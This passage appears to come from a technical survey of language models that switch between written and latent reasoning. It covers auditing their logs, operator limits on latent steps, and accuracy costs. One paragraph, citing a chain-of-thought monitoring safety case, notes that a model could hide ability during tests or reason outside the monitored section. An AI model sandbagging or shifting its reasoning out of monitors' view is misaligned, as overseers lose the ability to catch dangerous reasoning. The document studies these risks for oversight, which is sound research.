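Developers could in principle add this kind of training to SWITCH, whose curriculum starts from spans of known text. They wouldn't have to change the rule for when to switch, but they would still need to run the faithfulness tests described in the previous section on the resulting model.

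### One problem, three records

Take the pen problem again, in which a shop gives away 5 of its 24 pens and takes in $38 for the rest. Suppose that three models, using SwiReasoning, TARPO and SWITCH, all forget the five pens and answer $48. With full logging, a reviewer might have these invented records:

| System | Readable reasoning | Other logged information |
|---|---|---|
| SwiReasoning | 4×6=24; 24×2=48 | Two latent steps before the text; entropies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3 at the first three steps; the likeliest tokens at each latent step |
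| TARPO | 4×6=24; 24×2=48 | One latent step, at the second "24"; router probability of 0.8 for latent; a mixture of 55% "24" and 45% "19" |
| SWITCH | 4×6=24; latent span; 24×2=48 | Opening probability of 0.6; four latent vectors |

With SwiReasoning, the reviewer can confirm both decisions. The second entropy, 0.7, was above the reference of 0.6, so the model stayed in latent mode, and the third was below it, so the model returned to text. The solution was too short for another latent block, given the 512-step window. The mistake is visible where the model multiplied 24 by 2 without subtracting anything. The reviewer can't tell from the record whether the opening latent steps contributed to it. Running the problem again with latent mode off would help, because if the mistake remained, latent reasoning wasn't necessary to produce it.

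A reviewer who had only TARPO's transcript would see an ordinary "24". The logged mixture also shows that the correct number, 19, had almost half the weight. Even with the mixture, the reviewer wouldn't know why the router chose a latent step there or how the model used the two numbers.

SWITCH's record has a gap where the subtraction should be, so the reviewer can't tell whether the model skipped the subtraction, got it wrong or ignored the result. The gap shows the reviewer where to look, but the length of the latent span and its decoded vectors wouldn't do much to explain what happened there.

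### Limits at run time

Some settings in the first table, such as zero latent steps in Coconut or a ban on SWITCH's opening token, guarantee ordinary text. Thresholds and biases are usually weaker controls because they only change how often latent steps occur.

An operator could lower the score of SWITCH's opening token before the softmax. Subtracting 2.2 divides the token's odds by about nine, which would reduce a probability of 0.48 to about 0.09. The effect could be larger if the model always picks the most likely token. After reinforcement learning, the opening token led its closest competitor by an average of only 0.08 in log probability at annotated positions, compared with 3.48 before, so even a small reduction would then prevent many spans. These estimates are based on the published probabilities, but SWITCH's developers didn't test the change.

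The switch cap in SwiReasoning (Shi et al.) cuts short the written reasoning as well as the latent reasoning. An operator who wanted three latent blocks followed by unlimited text would need a different rule, such as blocking any return to latent mode after the third latent block.

Limits on latent reasoning matter most when an overseer relies on the text to catch dangerous behaviour. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, describes how to build a structured argument that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The argument must show that the model can't complete a dangerous task without written reasoning, and that a monitor will catch the dangerous reasoning it does write. Schulz allows latent reasoning that the text leaves out, as long as tests show that latent reasoning alone isn't enough for the dangerous task.

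For a switching model, those tests would have to allow at least as many latent steps as the model can take in use. This is possible with a firm cap, such as Coconut's six steps, but SwiReasoning doesn't limit the length of a latent block. Schulz also points out two ways such a test can mislead. If the tester blocks only the thinking section, the model can still reason in its reply and so look more capable than it is. A model might also hide its ability during the test, which makes it look safer than it is.

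### What turning latent steps off costs

Turning off latent steps in a training-free method restores the original model, so it loses only what the method had gained. The loss is harder to judge for a model trained with latent steps, because the model may depend on them.

*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* tested this by running the same trained weights both ways. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to reason in soft embeddings with added random noise. They covered five combinations of model and training data, with three random seeds each. The table averages the published scores for those five combinations.

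| How the trained models reasoned | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, always the likeliest token | 79.5% | 46.4% | 20.3% |
| Soft embeddings without noise | 78.6% | 45.0% | 19.2% |
| Sampled text | 72.9% | 40.1% | 16.7% |
| Soft embeddings with noise | 75.1% | 41.9% | 17.9% |
| Sampled text, 32 attempts | 97.9% | 83.2% | 56.6% |
| Soft embeddings with noise, 32 attempts | 95.1% | 78.7% | 53.8% |

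When the models always picked the most likely token, text scored higher in 12 of the 15 comparisons and tied in two, with an average lead of 1.1 points. Many of the individual gaps were small compared with the variation between seeds.

With one attempt, sampled text scored 1.7 points lower on average than noisy soft embeddings, but with 32 attempts it scored higher in all 15 comparisons. The text was sampled from the model's original probabilities, while the soft embeddings used a temperature of 0.5, which favours likely tokens. That temperature would turn distribution A from the first section, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), into about (0.66, 0.24, 0.11). An operator who turns off soft embeddings may therefore need to change the sampling temperature as well.

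The paper's conclusion that training on soft embeddings and then reasoning in text works best overall is too strong for a single attempt. On MATH-500, the three soft-trained models whose training data came from MATH or DeepScaleR, another set of mathematics problems, scored 4.3 to 4.9 points below models trained on ordinary text. Both groups reasoned in text at test time and always picked the most likely token. Soft training did better with 32 attempts. It also avoided a failure in Llama 3.1 8B, which, after training on GSM8K, scored 44.7% on MATH-500 with soft training but only 20.2% with text training.

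These models reasoned in soft embeddings throughout and never chose when to switch. Their latent inputs were also mixtures of familiar token embeddings, so the change to text may have been small. The result is encouraging for a system like TARPO, though it doesn't come from one, and is weaker evidence about systems that pass hidden states forward.

Newer tests on models that do switch are less reassuring. HybridAgent clearly lost accuracy when it couldn't enter latent mode, as the first table shows. SWITCH seemed to lose little accuracy when the software skipped its latent steps, but its answers changed on 26% of the problems, or about 13 of 50. Some of those changes must have offset others. Small disturbances can alter a long solution even in ordinary text, so the 26% doesn't measure how much reasoning the latent steps contained. But an overseer still can't safely use a text-only run to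 predict the model's answer when latent steps are allowed.

*Latent-GRPO* (2026) reports that on difficult mathematics problems, its latent models beat models trained with GRPO on ordinary text by more than 4 points, with reasoning chains less than a third as long. This is a reason to build models that reason latently. But because the result compares two training methods, it doesn't show how much accuracy a trained latent model would lose if an operator made it write out all its reasoning.

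### Control through training

Before deployment, developers can also influence how often a model uses latent steps. TARPO has two controls for this, the router's starting bias and the penalty for moving away from it. Zhang and colleagues also tested the penalty outside mathematics, on HumanEval. A 3B model scored 63.6% with the penalty and 60.3% without it, though this difference could be due to chance. Its responses averaged 256 steps with the penalty, down from 302 without it.

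Rewards have a less predictable effect on how often a model uses latent reasoning. With a reward for latent reasoning, SWITCH first used it less and later used it in every response. HybridAgent came to use it more without such a reward. The training settings don't determine how often the finished model uses latent reasoning, so a developer has to measure it.

A developer could also reward the model for staying in text. TARPO's router penalty comes closest to this. Such a reward would apply to all reasoning equally, so it would avoid the risk that comes with penalizing suspicious text (see the previous section).

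Training could also reduce the accuracy a model loses when an operator turns off latent steps at run time. If developers blocked latent steps in some training runs, the model would practise solving problems without them. The TARPO and SWITCH papers report no such experiment. It would need to compare the same trained weights on the same problems with and without latent steps, as *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* does.
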